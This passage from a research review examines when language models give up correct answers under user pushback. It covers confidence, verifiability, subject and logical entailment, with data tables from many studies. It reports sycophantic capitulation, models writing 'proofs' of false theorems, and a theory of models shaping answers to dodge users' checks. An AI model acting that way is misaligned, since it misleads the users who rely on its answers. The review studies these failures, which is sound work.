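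Sampling agreement, by contrast, may predict hold rates too easily. If a challenge makes a model answer afresh, the hold rate will match sampling agreement even though the challenge puts no more pressure on one answer than another.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, largely avoided this problem. They sampled answers to medical, economics and business questions 100 times from each of six open models, and 50 times from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model then chose among four options, and the user suggested a fifth, wrong one. They counted only switches to this fifth option, which the model couldn't have chosen the first time. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched, first for questions on which all samples agreed, then for those on which they differed.

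| Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 → 39.6 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 24.9 → 48.2 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 → 35.1 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 24.3 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 10.1 → 37.6 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 7.0 → 77.2 |
| Business | 16.2 → 29.9 | 13.9 → 29.9 | 10.0 → 53.6 |

With few exceptions, models switched answers more often when their samples were divided. The difference was negligible for GPT-5.4 on diagnosis and for OLMo 3.1 32B on treatment and business.

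Guo and colleagues call a switch "pure sycophancy" when all 100 of the model's samples had agreed on the answer, and such switches were common. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 9.9 percent of all economics questions. The two rates in the table imply that its samples were divided on only about 4 percent of those questions, or roughly 35 of 844, so about two thirds of its switches came from questions on which its samples all agreed.

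Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in newer models, after subtracting the answers that changed without any objection. An opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's moral verdicts by 92 points on the ten stories where its samples were most evenly split, and by 17.5 points where all 21 samples agreed. Most stories were in the unanimous group, so that group still accounted for about half the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not move at any level of agreement among its samples.

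Sampling agreement is therefore a useful warning that an answer is fragile, but it barely distinguishes among the answers that matter most for entrenchment. An answer counts as a belief here only if the model gives it reliably, so researchers remove the questions on which the model wavers. Nearly all the remaining answers have sampling agreement close to 100 percent. If a model answers "oxygen" to one question and "China" to another in every sample, the two answers score the same, yet one may be much easier to dislodge. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a finer measure, such as token confidence or P(True), or must challenge the model repeatedly.

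### Confidence or correctness?

Models usually hold correct answers more firmly than wrong ones. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, the difference in hold rate ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since confident answers are also more often correct, confidence might predict hold rates without itself making answers harder to dislodge. For instance, a model might reconsider each disputed answer from scratch and return to the correct ones because its reasoning leads to them again.

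Looking only at initially correct answers rules out this explanation, and the link with confidence remains. Deference-consistency measured with P(True) averaged 0.83 for GPT-4o mini, 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Llama's average stayed near zero, at 0.06. Measured with sampling agreement, it was between 0.61 and 0.71 for the three open models.

The link was weaker among wrong answers in every comparison, and it disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average was −0.06. Confidence may therefore be a better predictor of which correct answers a model will keep than of which wrong ones. Some groups were tiny, however. Llama answered only about 91 SimpleQA questions correctly, so each of its ten groups of correct answers on that dataset held about nine.

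Correct answers aren't always harder to dislodge either. In an arithmetic task, Huang and Zhang had a user state the opposite of Claude Haiku 4.5's answer. After they adjusted for answers that changed without pressure, the model abandoned correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of the effect they attribute to uncertainty may be due to whether the answer was correct. Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only correct answers and found a related sign of uncertainty in the wording. Answers that hedged more or ran longer were more likely to flip when the model later read an argument for another option.

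The strongest evidence that confidence poorly predicts whether an answer will hold comes from *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), which measured how often models gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong one. The prompt either attributed the wrong answer to other speakers or gave no source. Even when a model had put more than 99 percent probability on the correct answer, seeing an unattributed wrong answer made it switch 52 to 70 percent of the time. After switching, models gave the new answer an average probability of 92 percent.

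Initial confidence only weakly predicted which answers would flip under pushback. In a randomly chosen pair of one answer that flipped and one that held, the one that flipped had started with less confidence 62% of the time (the median across tests), compared with 50% expected by chance.

The same behaviour can produce both this result and the high scores for deference-consistency. Model A in the invented example, whose hold rate doubles from 40 to 80 percent as confidence rises, would score only 0.67 on this second measure. Model C would score 0.52. A score of 0.62 would fit a model whose hold rate rose from about 46 percent in the least confident fifth of answers to 74 percent in the most confident fifth. That is a substantial difference on average, but confidence would still often put two particular answers in the wrong order.

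### A threshold that moves with the objection

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident a model must be in an answer to keep it after an objection of known strength. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, then told them that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, had chosen the other option. This adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its accuracy and its answer.

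According to probability theory, a model should switch its answer when an adviser disagrees only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The adviser had a 30 percent chance of disagreeing if the model was right and a 70 percent chance if it was wrong. The model's confidence should therefore fall to (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79 percent, and it should keep its answer.

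Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, needed far more confidence than that to hold its ground when its own first answer was hidden from it:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is rational | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss, but when it disagreed, Gemma still abandoned most answers it held with less than 77 percent confidence. On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect.

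Gemma nearly always switched its answer when its confidence was below the threshold and mostly kept it when its confidence was above, with an abrupt change between the two. This looks like the cut-off in credibility-limited revision, where an agent accepts an objection only if the disputed belief is low enough in its ordering. A more reliable adviser raised the cut-off, as one would expect if reliability strengthens the objection but leaves the ordering unchanged. However, the curves average over many questions, so they don't show whether each question kept its place in the ordering.

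In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its first answer, and this made Gemma much less likely to change it. Opposing advice changed 85 percent of Gemma's answers when they were hidden from it and 39 percent when they were visible. The effect vanished when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no new information.

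The two biases pull in opposite directions and partly cancel. Opposing advice left Gemma's confidence 30 points too low on average when the answer was hidden, but about 9 points too high when it was visible. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also showed both biases. However, all the advice was presented as coming from another model with a stated accuracy, whereas a user who writes "You are wrong!" gives no such figure. The study also didn't separate correct first answers from wrong ones.

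### Does confidence cause a model to hold?

The evidence so far is correlational, except where the advice itself was changed. An easy question might make a model both confident and steadfast without the confidence causing the steadfastness. A stronger test would change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence predicts when models abstain, rather than when they change an answer under pushback. They gave four models SimpleQA questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Models abstained more often when they had been less confident the first time. Token confidence and stated confidence each helped to predict abstention, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

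The researchers then changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. To find the pattern, they compared 25 questions on which the model was confident with 25 on which it wasn't, all of which it had answered correctly. The model abstained less when they added the pattern and more when they subtracted it.

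This is good evidence that something like confidence can drive a model's decisions. But some of the effect may come from how the researchers chose the pattern. They defined a confident question as one with a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern probably makes the model less inclined to abstain as well as more confident in an answer. More importantly, nobody disputed the model's answers in this experiment. A model could use confidence to decide whether to answer but still defer to the user when challenged. To test this directly, researchers could repeat the steering just before a challenge and check whether hold rates rise.

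Pal and colleagues did steer models during a challenge, but with a different pattern, which they found by comparing the model's activity when it kept its answer with its activity when it changed it. On GPQA, with confidence measured by P(True), steering with the best pattern and strength raised deference-consistency from −0.47 to 0.46 for Mistral Small and from 0.22 to 0.56 for Llama. They conclude that models have internal representations of confidence-guided revision that steering can amplify.

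The result doesn't establish that much. The pattern separates answers the model keeps from answers it changes, rather than confident answers from unconfident ones, so it may affect the model's readiness to yield instead of its confidence. The researchers also chose the layer and strength using some of the same questions on which they reported the improvement. Other attempts have failed to find such a pattern, as the title of *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) indicates.

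### Asking a model how confident it is

The easiest way for a user of a released assistant to measure its confidence is to ask for a rating. Saadat and Nemzer did this in a third branch of their experiment, after the branches with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". The models rated their confidence in each first answer from 1 to 100. Each model's score was its average rating over 200 questions, with ratings counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones.

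| Model | Confidence score | Score for always answering 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −8.9 | −27.0 |

Saadat and Nemzer conclude that good calibration, meaning confidence that matches accuracy, isn't enough to keep a model's answers stable. GPT-5.2 had the second-best calibration score but changed more than half its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?".

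However, the score is a weak measure of calibration because it depends heavily on how many questions a model gets right. The third column shows the score each model would have received if it had always reported full confidence, calculated from its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro did no better than that, so its high score comes from its accuracy and needn't mean that its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is also between models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 gave up the answers it had rated lowest, as an entrenchment ordering based on confidence would predict.

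Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, studied the gap between what a model reports and how certain it is internally. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then read an opposing claim. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. For the two open models, the researchers could see the probability the model assigned to each of the seven ratings.

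In Qwen3.5-9B, opinions moved slightly more when stated confidence exceeded internal certainty, with a correlation of 0.18. In Llama 3.3 70B, that gap made no significant difference, but opinions moved more when internal uncertainty changed more between the first and second ratings, with a correlation of 0.19. Both correlations account for less than 4 percent of the variation. The change in uncertainty also can't be used to predict shifts in opinion, because researchers can measure it only after the persuasion has happened.

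Qi and Lerman also report that models hardly moved on clearly false claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism. This finding depends partly on how they scored movement. They divided each shift by the strength of the message, from 1 to 16, so a two-point shift counts as 2 after the weakest message and as 0.125 after the strongest. When the World Health Organization was the supposed source, all four models moved on these claims by an average of one to two points, which is a real change on a seven-point scale.

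Asking a model how confident it is may weaken its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) put six models through up to four rounds of persuasion on yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech. In one version, the model also rated its confidence from 0 to 5 each time it answered. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude hold it more firmly, so the researchers expected the ratings to make the models' answers harder to change.

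In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the ratings made models less resistant on average. The largest drops were on judgments of hate speech, where Qwen2.5-7B's resistance to the basic arguments fell from 61 to 5 percent. On general facts, the same model's resistance fell only from 58 to 53 percent. Two of the weaker models became more resistant in some tests, and Mistral 7B gained 36 points on general facts. The measure divides the number of correct answers that turn wrong by the total number of questions, so a question the model got wrong at the start counts as resisted.

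The ratings did partly predict whether and when the model would change its answer. Answers that the model kept through every round had high ratings throughout, while ratings for the others declined round by round before the model changed them. Answers with lower initial ratings also tended to change earlier. Huang and colleagues suggest that stated confidence could serve as an early warning, even though asking for it can do harm.

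In tests by Pal and colleagues, three open models apparently benefited from the same request. When told to end each answer with a percentage for their confidence, their deference-consistency, measured by sampling agreement, rose to between 0.77 and 0.83. Telling the models to "stick to beliefs you are confident in" and be flexible about others helped Llama and Gemma but not Mistral. Gemma improved just as much when told only to answer briefly, so mentioning confidence may not have caused the improvement. Most of the improvement came from wrong answers. Among correct answers, asking for a percentage lowered Llama's score from 0.71 to 0.63.

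The two findings are compatible because one concerns how many answers a model gives up and the other concerns which ones. Asking a model for its confidence could make it give up more answers overall, starting with those it is least confident in.

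## Do the subject and the ease of checking decide which answers are held?

The *verifiability* of an answer is how easily someone can check it from the question alone. For example, anyone who can multiply can check that 17 × 24 is 408. But a person or a model can't work out the year the Berlin Wall fell from the question, and has to remember it or look it up.

Verifiability might affect which answers a model holds, because a model can derive some answers again without relying on the user. If a user disputes that 17 × 24 = 408, the model can redo the multiplication, but if the user disputes a date, the model can only consult the same memory, and the user may know better. A sensible agent would then hold the product more firmly than the date, even if it had started out equally sure of both. AGM theory contains an extreme version of this, in which an agent whose logic includes arithmetic cannot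 give up 17 × 24 = 408 at all, because it is a logical truth.

How easy an answer is to check also depends on who is checking. A mathematician may confirm in minutes an answer that a small model could never derive. Ease of checking also can't explain every difference in how firmly a model holds its answers, since it has to recall both oxygen's atomic number and the country that grew the most rice rather than work them out.

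### Comparing subjects

Mathematics and medicine seem a natural comparison, since many mathematical answers can be derived and most medical ones have to be remembered. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on both. The models changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, but only about 15 percent of all cases were changes for the worse, while in 44 percent the new answer was correct. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise the benchmark for counting every change as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses it but counts only correct answers that turn wrong. *SycEval*'s headline rates pool the two subjects, so they don't show in which one the models held their answers better.

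In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions across 13 subjects. They asked each question twice, the second time adding a confident false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician vouching for a wrong option. The models read the claim before answering, so this is context conflict rather than pushback. They report that models adopted the false answer on 94 percent of international law questions but only 43 percent of elementary mathematics questions.

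That contrast seems to describe a single model, so it is not good evidence that verifiability protects an answer. GPT-4 adopted the false answer on 94.2 percent of international law questions, while the average for all 22 models across all subjects was about 38 percent. The same analysis puts abstract algebra and college mathematics in the most vulnerable group, alongside law, and GPT-4 gave way on 86 percent of the abstract algebra questions. If verifiability does protect an answer, it may do so only when the model is good enough at the subject to check it.

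GPT-5's results look closer to what verifiability would predict, but the differences between subjects mostly reflect where it makes mistakes even without pushback. It gave the expert's false answer to none of the elementary mathematics questions, 2 percent in abstract algebra, 5 percent in international law and 9 percent in a set called global facts. Across all subjects it gave the false answer 47 times, and in 35 of those cases it had chosen the same wrong option before seeing the expert's claim. It switched from a correct answer to the false one in only 7 of 1,201 cases.

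*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested pushback in simulated tutoring. A student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back by using advanced jargon, citing class notes or a teacher, or pleading not to be told they are wrong. The study scored the tutor's second reply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way about 14 percent of the time. The table pools the two models' results. "Judges disagreed" is the share of replies on which two automated judges gave different verdicts.

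| Subject | Tutor gave way | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| Economics | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Mathematics | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Physics | 13.2% | 12.1% |
| Computer science | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| Biology | 10.4% | 8.6% |

Mathematics falls in the middle, above biology, where students mostly have to remember facts. However, the mathematical misconceptions concern ideas such as what an equals sign means, which a tutor can't settle by calculating. A claim's subject therefore doesn't reliably show how easily a model can check it.

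The ranking of subjects is also uncertain. The two judges disagreed on 530 replies, and the researchers decided that the tutor had given way in 520 of them, about four fifths of all the failures in the table. When the researchers checked 98 replies the judges had agreed on, they changed 10 from a pass to a failure. Missed failures at that rate could easily change the order of subjects that differ by only a few points. Each subject also has only 42 misconceptions in the test set, and the failures cluster in a few of them.

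The order of subjects also changes with the kind of pressure. Claude gave way on 30 percent of chemistry dialogues and 26 percent of mathematics dialogues when the student used jargon, but on only 3 percent of physics dialogues when the student pleaded. GPT-5.2 gave way most often in economics under pleading, at 29 percent.

Results for the sciences differ between studies. Pulipaka and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found the fewest failures in science and technology and the most in conversations about family and friends. In the tutoring test, chemistry was the weakest subject. But the two studies measure different things. Pulipaka and colleagues count unearned praise and unfair blame among the failures, and these may come up more often in personal conversations.

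The results for economics also conflict. Economics was the second-weakest subject in the tutoring test, but in the tests by Guo and colleagues, models held economics answers better than medical ones when all their earlier samples had agreed.

### False theorems

Mathematics allows a closer test, because researchers can check whether a model can solve a problem before they mislead it. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) turned 501 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements and asked 11 models to prove them. The false claim comes in the first message, so the model has no earlier answer to defend. A model yields if it misses the error and writes a "proof".

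GPT-5 yielded least often, on 28.5 percent of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, on 70.1 percent. Petrov and colleagues also gave each model the original, true version of the 318 problems that required a proof. The table compares the problems each model could solve in that version with those it couldn't.

| Model | Yielded on problems it could solve | Yielded on problems it could not solve |
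|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok-4 | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.5% |

All 11 models yielded more on problems they couldn't solve, though the difference was negligible for Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B. This fits the idea that a model resists a false claim when it can work out the truth, but the false versions of harder problems may also be harder to spot. Being able to solve a problem didn't guarantee resistance, since even GPT-5 "proved" a false version of one in five problems that it could solve.

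The remaining 183 problems had a single final answer, usually a number, and the false version was a request to show that a wrong answer was right. A model can check such a claim by computing the answer. To compare the two kinds fairly, Petrov and colleagues picked proof problems for each model on which its accuracy was within 2 percentage points of its accuracy on final answers. Most models still yielded more on proofs, by up to 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. Grok-4 and both DeepSeek models yielded more on final answers, by 18.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers don't explain these exceptions. The matching is also imperfect, because they checked final answers against the known answer but used another language model to score proofs.

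Models also yielded less in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics. Petrov and colleagues suggest this is because models can more easily confirm or refute algebraic claims by manipulating symbols. But ease of checking may not fully explain the difference. In their geometry transcripts, open models often began by turning the problem into algebra and found that the claim was false. They then speculated that a purely geometric argument might still support it, and wrote a flawed one.

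If checking protects a model from false claims, telling it to check should make it yield less. An instruction to validate the problem before solving it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of yielding by 34.4 points, to about 36 percent. But such an instruction also hints that something may be wrong, which could make any model more suspicious. Two further prompts, tested only on Qwen3-4B, partly separate these effects. Telling the model firmly that it need not go along with the problem statement lowered its rate from 55.5 to 49.4 percent, while telling it to look for a counterexample first lowered the rate to 44.6 percent. Searching for a counterexample may help more than the warning alone, but the margin of error on each figure is about 4 points, so the difference between the two prompts could be chance.

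### An insistent student and a correct solution

Engineering problems with exact answers test whether a model keeps a checkable answer when a user objects. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) used 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. The geometry and the loads determine the force in every bar, so a model can confirm a solution by following a standard procedure.

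The researchers first had 13 models solve the problems. Then they showed each model a correct worked solution from a student who was convinced that it was wrong. The student said that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. The model hadn't given an answer of its own in this conversation, so it was defending the student's work rather than its own. These four models cover the range:

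| Model | Solved alone | Confirmed correct work | Rejected correct work on problems it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% | 1.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% | 50.0% |

All these problems are equally checkable in principle, and the last column includes only problems that the model had already solved. Yet the rate at which models rejected correct work ranges from under 2 percent to half. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many more problems than MiniMax-M3 but rejected correct work more often. Being easy to check doesn't protect an answer unless the model relies on the check when someone disagrees.

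Most of the models seem able to check solutions. When a student asked neutrally about a solution with one planted error, these models found the error in at least 90 percent of cases. But Apostolakis and colleagues never asked the neutral question about a correct solution, so the rejection rates may partly reflect a tendency in some models to look for faults in any work they are shown. The study also used only one wording and one reply per problem.

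Some of the problems came from textbooks and the researchers wrote the rest. Most models confirmed correct work less often on the new problems, with a gap of 19 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 15 for each of the three open models. Their ability to solve the two kinds of problem differed less, by at most 9 points for any model. Models may defend solutions more firmly when those solutions appeared in their training data, as the frequency account would predict, but the researchers didn't check whether the textbook problems were in that data.

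Huang and Zhang's arithmetic results suggest the same thing. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept disputed answers more often when they were wrong than when they were correct. If it had recalculated them, it should have kept the correct ones more often.

### Reversals in medicine

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 1.2 million trials on five open models. They took 500 medical questions and wrote one plausible false claim for each. The user made the false claim in the first message in half of the trials, and after the model had answered in the other half. For the second group, the researchers kept only trials in which the model's first answer was correct. Models reversed 7.0 percent of these correct answers, and accepted the false claim in 2.5 percent of the trials where it came first. Fanous and colleagues had instead found more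 yielding when the challenge came before an answer, though they also counted changes from wrong answers to correct ones.

Ping and colleagues found that reversals depended more on the question than on the language model. In their statistical model, a question one standard deviation more vulnerable than average had 16 times the odds of a reversal, while a language model one standard deviation more vulnerable had 5.6 times the odds. Nikeghbal and colleagues, however, had found that the language model mattered far more than the subject. Both findings can be true, because questions within one subject may differ far more than subjects do on average.

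Models yielded most often on questions about epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a certain disease. They yielded on 16.6 percent of these, compared with 1.8 to 5.5 percent in the other four categories (these figures combine both kinds of trial). This appears to support the idea that models hold answers more firmly when they can check them, since a model can partly work out a treatment from what it knows about the disease but has to remember a prevalence figure.

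The same experiment can test that reading. In half the trials, the researchers put the verified answer in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. This makes checking very easy, though it isn't verifiability as defined above, because the answer no longer has to come from the question. If epidemiology questions were vulnerable only because models couldn't check them, the gap should have closed. Models still yielded on 13.7 percent of epidemiology questions, compared with 20.2 percent without the verified answer, and no other category exceeded 5 percent. Something else about these questions must matter too. Perhaps a false number looks more plausible than a false treatment, or a few unusual questions raised the rate, since the category contains only 45.

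For medicine as a whole, the verified answer helped less after the model had already answered. It reduced acceptance of false claims in the first message from 3.7 to 1.3 percent, and reversals of correct answers from 7.8 to 6.3 percent. The second comparison probably understates the benefit, because models given the verified answer also get harder questions right at first, and those questions then count toward the reversal rate. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimate that removing the verified answer multiplied the odds of a reversal by 2.3.

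When a model can't check an answer itself, it has some reason to consider who is objecting. Models reversed 9.0 percent of correct answers for users who said they were physicians and 5.1 percent for laypeople. But citing a source made the objection less effective. The reversal rate fell from 8.7 percent with no evidence to 6.6 percent when the user cited an invented article and 5.7 percent when the user cited an invented expert consensus. By contrast, Fanous and colleagues had earlier found that challenges with citations led models to abandon the most correct answers.

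Ping and colleagues suggest that an invented source gives the model something to examine. In the written reasoning of two of the models, scrutiny of the user's claim and evidence took up 24 percent of the sentences when the source came after an answer and 18 percent when it came with the question. Models reversed themselves about 77 percent of the time when more than 40 percent of the reasoning was about their own earlier answer rather than the medical facts, and less than 2 percent of the time when few sentences were about that answer. Rechecking the facts may therefore help a model more than rechecking its answer. It could also be that models already about to give in start by criticising their earlier answer.

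### What the comparisons hold fixed

Subjects differ in many ways besides how easily their answers can be checked. A model may be more accurate or more confident in one subject than in another, or the user's false claims may be weaker there. Any of these differences could decide which answers the model holds.

| Study | Comparison | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebi and colleagues | 13 exam subjects | Multiple-choice format | Accuracy, confidence, the expert's wording |
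| Kasneci and Kasneci | Six school subjects | Form of the dialogue | Difficulty, confidence, plausibility of the misconception |
| Petrov and colleagues | Proofs and final answers | Accuracy, approximately | Confidence, kind of false claim |
| Ping and colleagues | Five kinds of medical question | Roles and evidence used in the challenge | Confidence, plausibility of the false claim |
| Guo and colleagues | Medicine, economics and business | Sampling agreement, multiple-choice format | Correctness, plausibility of the suggested answer |

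The results from Guo and colleagues are the most useful for separating subject from confidence. Even on questions where every earlier sample agreed, models switched answers almost three times as often in medical diagnosis as in economics, so sampling agreement can't explain the whole difference. Token confidence might still differ among those questions, and the researchers didn't rate how easily a model could check each answer.

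Petrov and colleagues tested directly whether a model's confidence could identify false proofs. The confidence that models reported was of limited use. It did no better than guessing for GPT-OSS-120B, and the two Qwen models reported more confidence when they had yielded. Measures based on the probabilities of the words in the proof, tested only on Qwen3-4B, did even worse.

None of these studies varies verifiability while keeping subject, accuracy and confidence the same. The accuracy-matched comparison of proofs and final answers comes closest, but three of its 11 models are exceptions. Verifiability therefore probably affects which answers models hold, but the evidence doesn't support using it to rank particular answers.

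### When users check only the surprising answers

Users can check answers too, and how they do it might shape which answers a company trains its model to give. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) develops an economic theory of this effect. In the theory, a company advertises how reliable its model is, but the model may be less reliable in the user's field. The user can't observe this directly, so she judges the model by its answers. The company therefore wants the answers to look like those of a model as reliable as advertised, and gains nothing from agreement itself.

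Suppose the user expects some quantity to be 50, and the model's evidence points to 60. An honest model answers with a weighted average of the two, giving its evidence more weight when that evidence is more precise. With a weight of 0.3, it answers 53. With the advertised weight of 0.97, it would answer 59.7. More reliable models therefore give answers further from the user's expectation, and a less reliable model can imitate them by exaggerating. If nobody checks, the company does best when the model multiplies every departure from the user's expectation by √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8, which makes its answer 55.4.

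Checking reveals the true value, which makes exaggeration riskier. But as long as the user checks all answers at the same rate, some exaggeration is still better than none. Even if she checks every answer, the best multiplier in this example is 1.06, and the model answers 53.2.

The result changes if the user checks surprising answers more often. The less reliable model's answers tend to be farther from the truth, so each check damages its reputation on average, even when it answered honestly. It can avoid checks by staying close to what the user expects. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the model's honest estimate is, so in the example any answer from 50 up to 53 would be sycophantic. They compute the best policy for one case with the same two weights, where the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer towards 25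 percent for a very surprising one. That policy is sycophantic for about 85 percent of the model's estimates and exaggerates the most extreme ones.

The theory predicts that, if advertised reliability stays fixed, sycophancy disappears as the model's reliability on a topic approaches either the advertised level or zero. Near the advertised level, there is little shortfall to hide. Near zero, the model's honest estimates all lie close to what the user expects, and it has to spread them out to pass for a reliable model. A larger gap between advertised and actual reliability on a topic therefore doesn't always mean more sycophancy. Widening the gap by raising advertised reliability makes sycophancy more common, but widening it by lowering actual reliability eventually makes sycophancy rarer.

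A further prediction is that, if the company advertises near-perfect reliability, the average shift towards the user is larger on topics where the uncertainty left after the model has seen its evidence is larger relative to the variation in its honest answers. This ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, when the weight on the evidence is 0.3, and 0.67 when the weight is 0.6. The comparison assumes that users on both topics check equally surprising answers equally often.

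The theory doesn't predict honesty even on topics that users can check easily. It predicts exaggeration if users check every answer at the same rate, and sycophancy can remain if they check mainly the surprising ones. The theory also concerns numerical estimates given to a user whose view the model already knows and who doesn't object afterwards. A counter-answer reveals what the user believes, so a company might have similar reasons to train a model to move towards that belief, but Cheng and Reshidi don't model this second turn.

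Cheng and Reshidi cite the contrast between international law and elementary mathematics as an example of the variation they want to explain. This is weak support because the contrast appears to come from GPT-4 alone. Problems graded by difficulty would be a better test. If models yield simply because they don't know the answer, they should yield more often as problems get harder for them. On Cheng and Reshidi's account, the rate should rise and then fall. Petrov and colleagues found that models yielded more often on unsolved problems, but dividing problems into solved and unsolved is too coarse to show whether the rate falls again among the hardest.

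## Do a model's related beliefs hold and fall together as logic requires?

The conditions on entrenchment constrain only logically related sentences, so hold rates for unrelated facts, such as those about oxygen, rice and Ouagadougou, can't violate them. A test of these conditions has to challenge beliefs that imply one another.

"Paris is the capital of France" implies "Paris is in France", assuming that a country's capital lies inside it. The dominance condition therefore requires a model to hold the second claim at least as firmly as the first. Suppose a model keeps "Paris is the capital of France" in 190 of 200 conversations but, under the same challenge, keeps "Paris is in France" in only 120 of 200. That violates dominance, even if each reply looks reasonable on its own. The reverse pattern would satisfy dominance, since Paris could stop being the capital and still be in France.

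The same pair allows a second test within a single conversation. If the model concedes that Paris may not be in France but still names Paris as the French capital, it has kept a belief that implies the one it gave up. A proper contraction would have removed both.

Testing conjunctions could help show whether a model holds its beliefs in a fixed order of firmness or flips its answers at random. Suppose a model keeps its answer about Canberra in 90 percent of conversations and its answer about Ouagadougou in 80 percent. If the order is fixed and only the cut-off for giving way varies between conversations, the model should keep "both answers are right" whenever it would keep its answer about Ouagadougou, which is 80 percent of the time. If each answer flips independently, the model should keep both only 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

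The studies below measure how well a belief fits with a model's other beliefs, and what else changes when a model accepts or loses a piece of information. They don't directly challenge pairs like those above.

### Graded belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts with two beliefs that a model supports equally in isolation, "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

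Their measure adapts an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On a simpler view, known as the Lockean thesis, an agent believes whatever it considers probable enough. Leitgeb also requires the belief to stay probable enough when the agent supposes any other proposition that it doesn't reject. One troublesome proposition is enough to fail this test. Graded belief stability instead counts the share of propositions that a belief survives:

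γ(P) = (number of x in X, other than P, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X, other than P)

X contains every proposition the model doesn't reject, including those it neither believes nor rejects. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief.

In this invented case, X has six members, so each belief is set against five others. Both beliefs have a probability of 0.90 on their own, and the threshold is 0.50. Norminsk and Jamoates are made-up places from the study's test materials.

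| Supposing that | "Paris is in France" | "Oslo is in Norway" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.90 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.90 | – |
| Surat is in India | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.86 | 0.15 |
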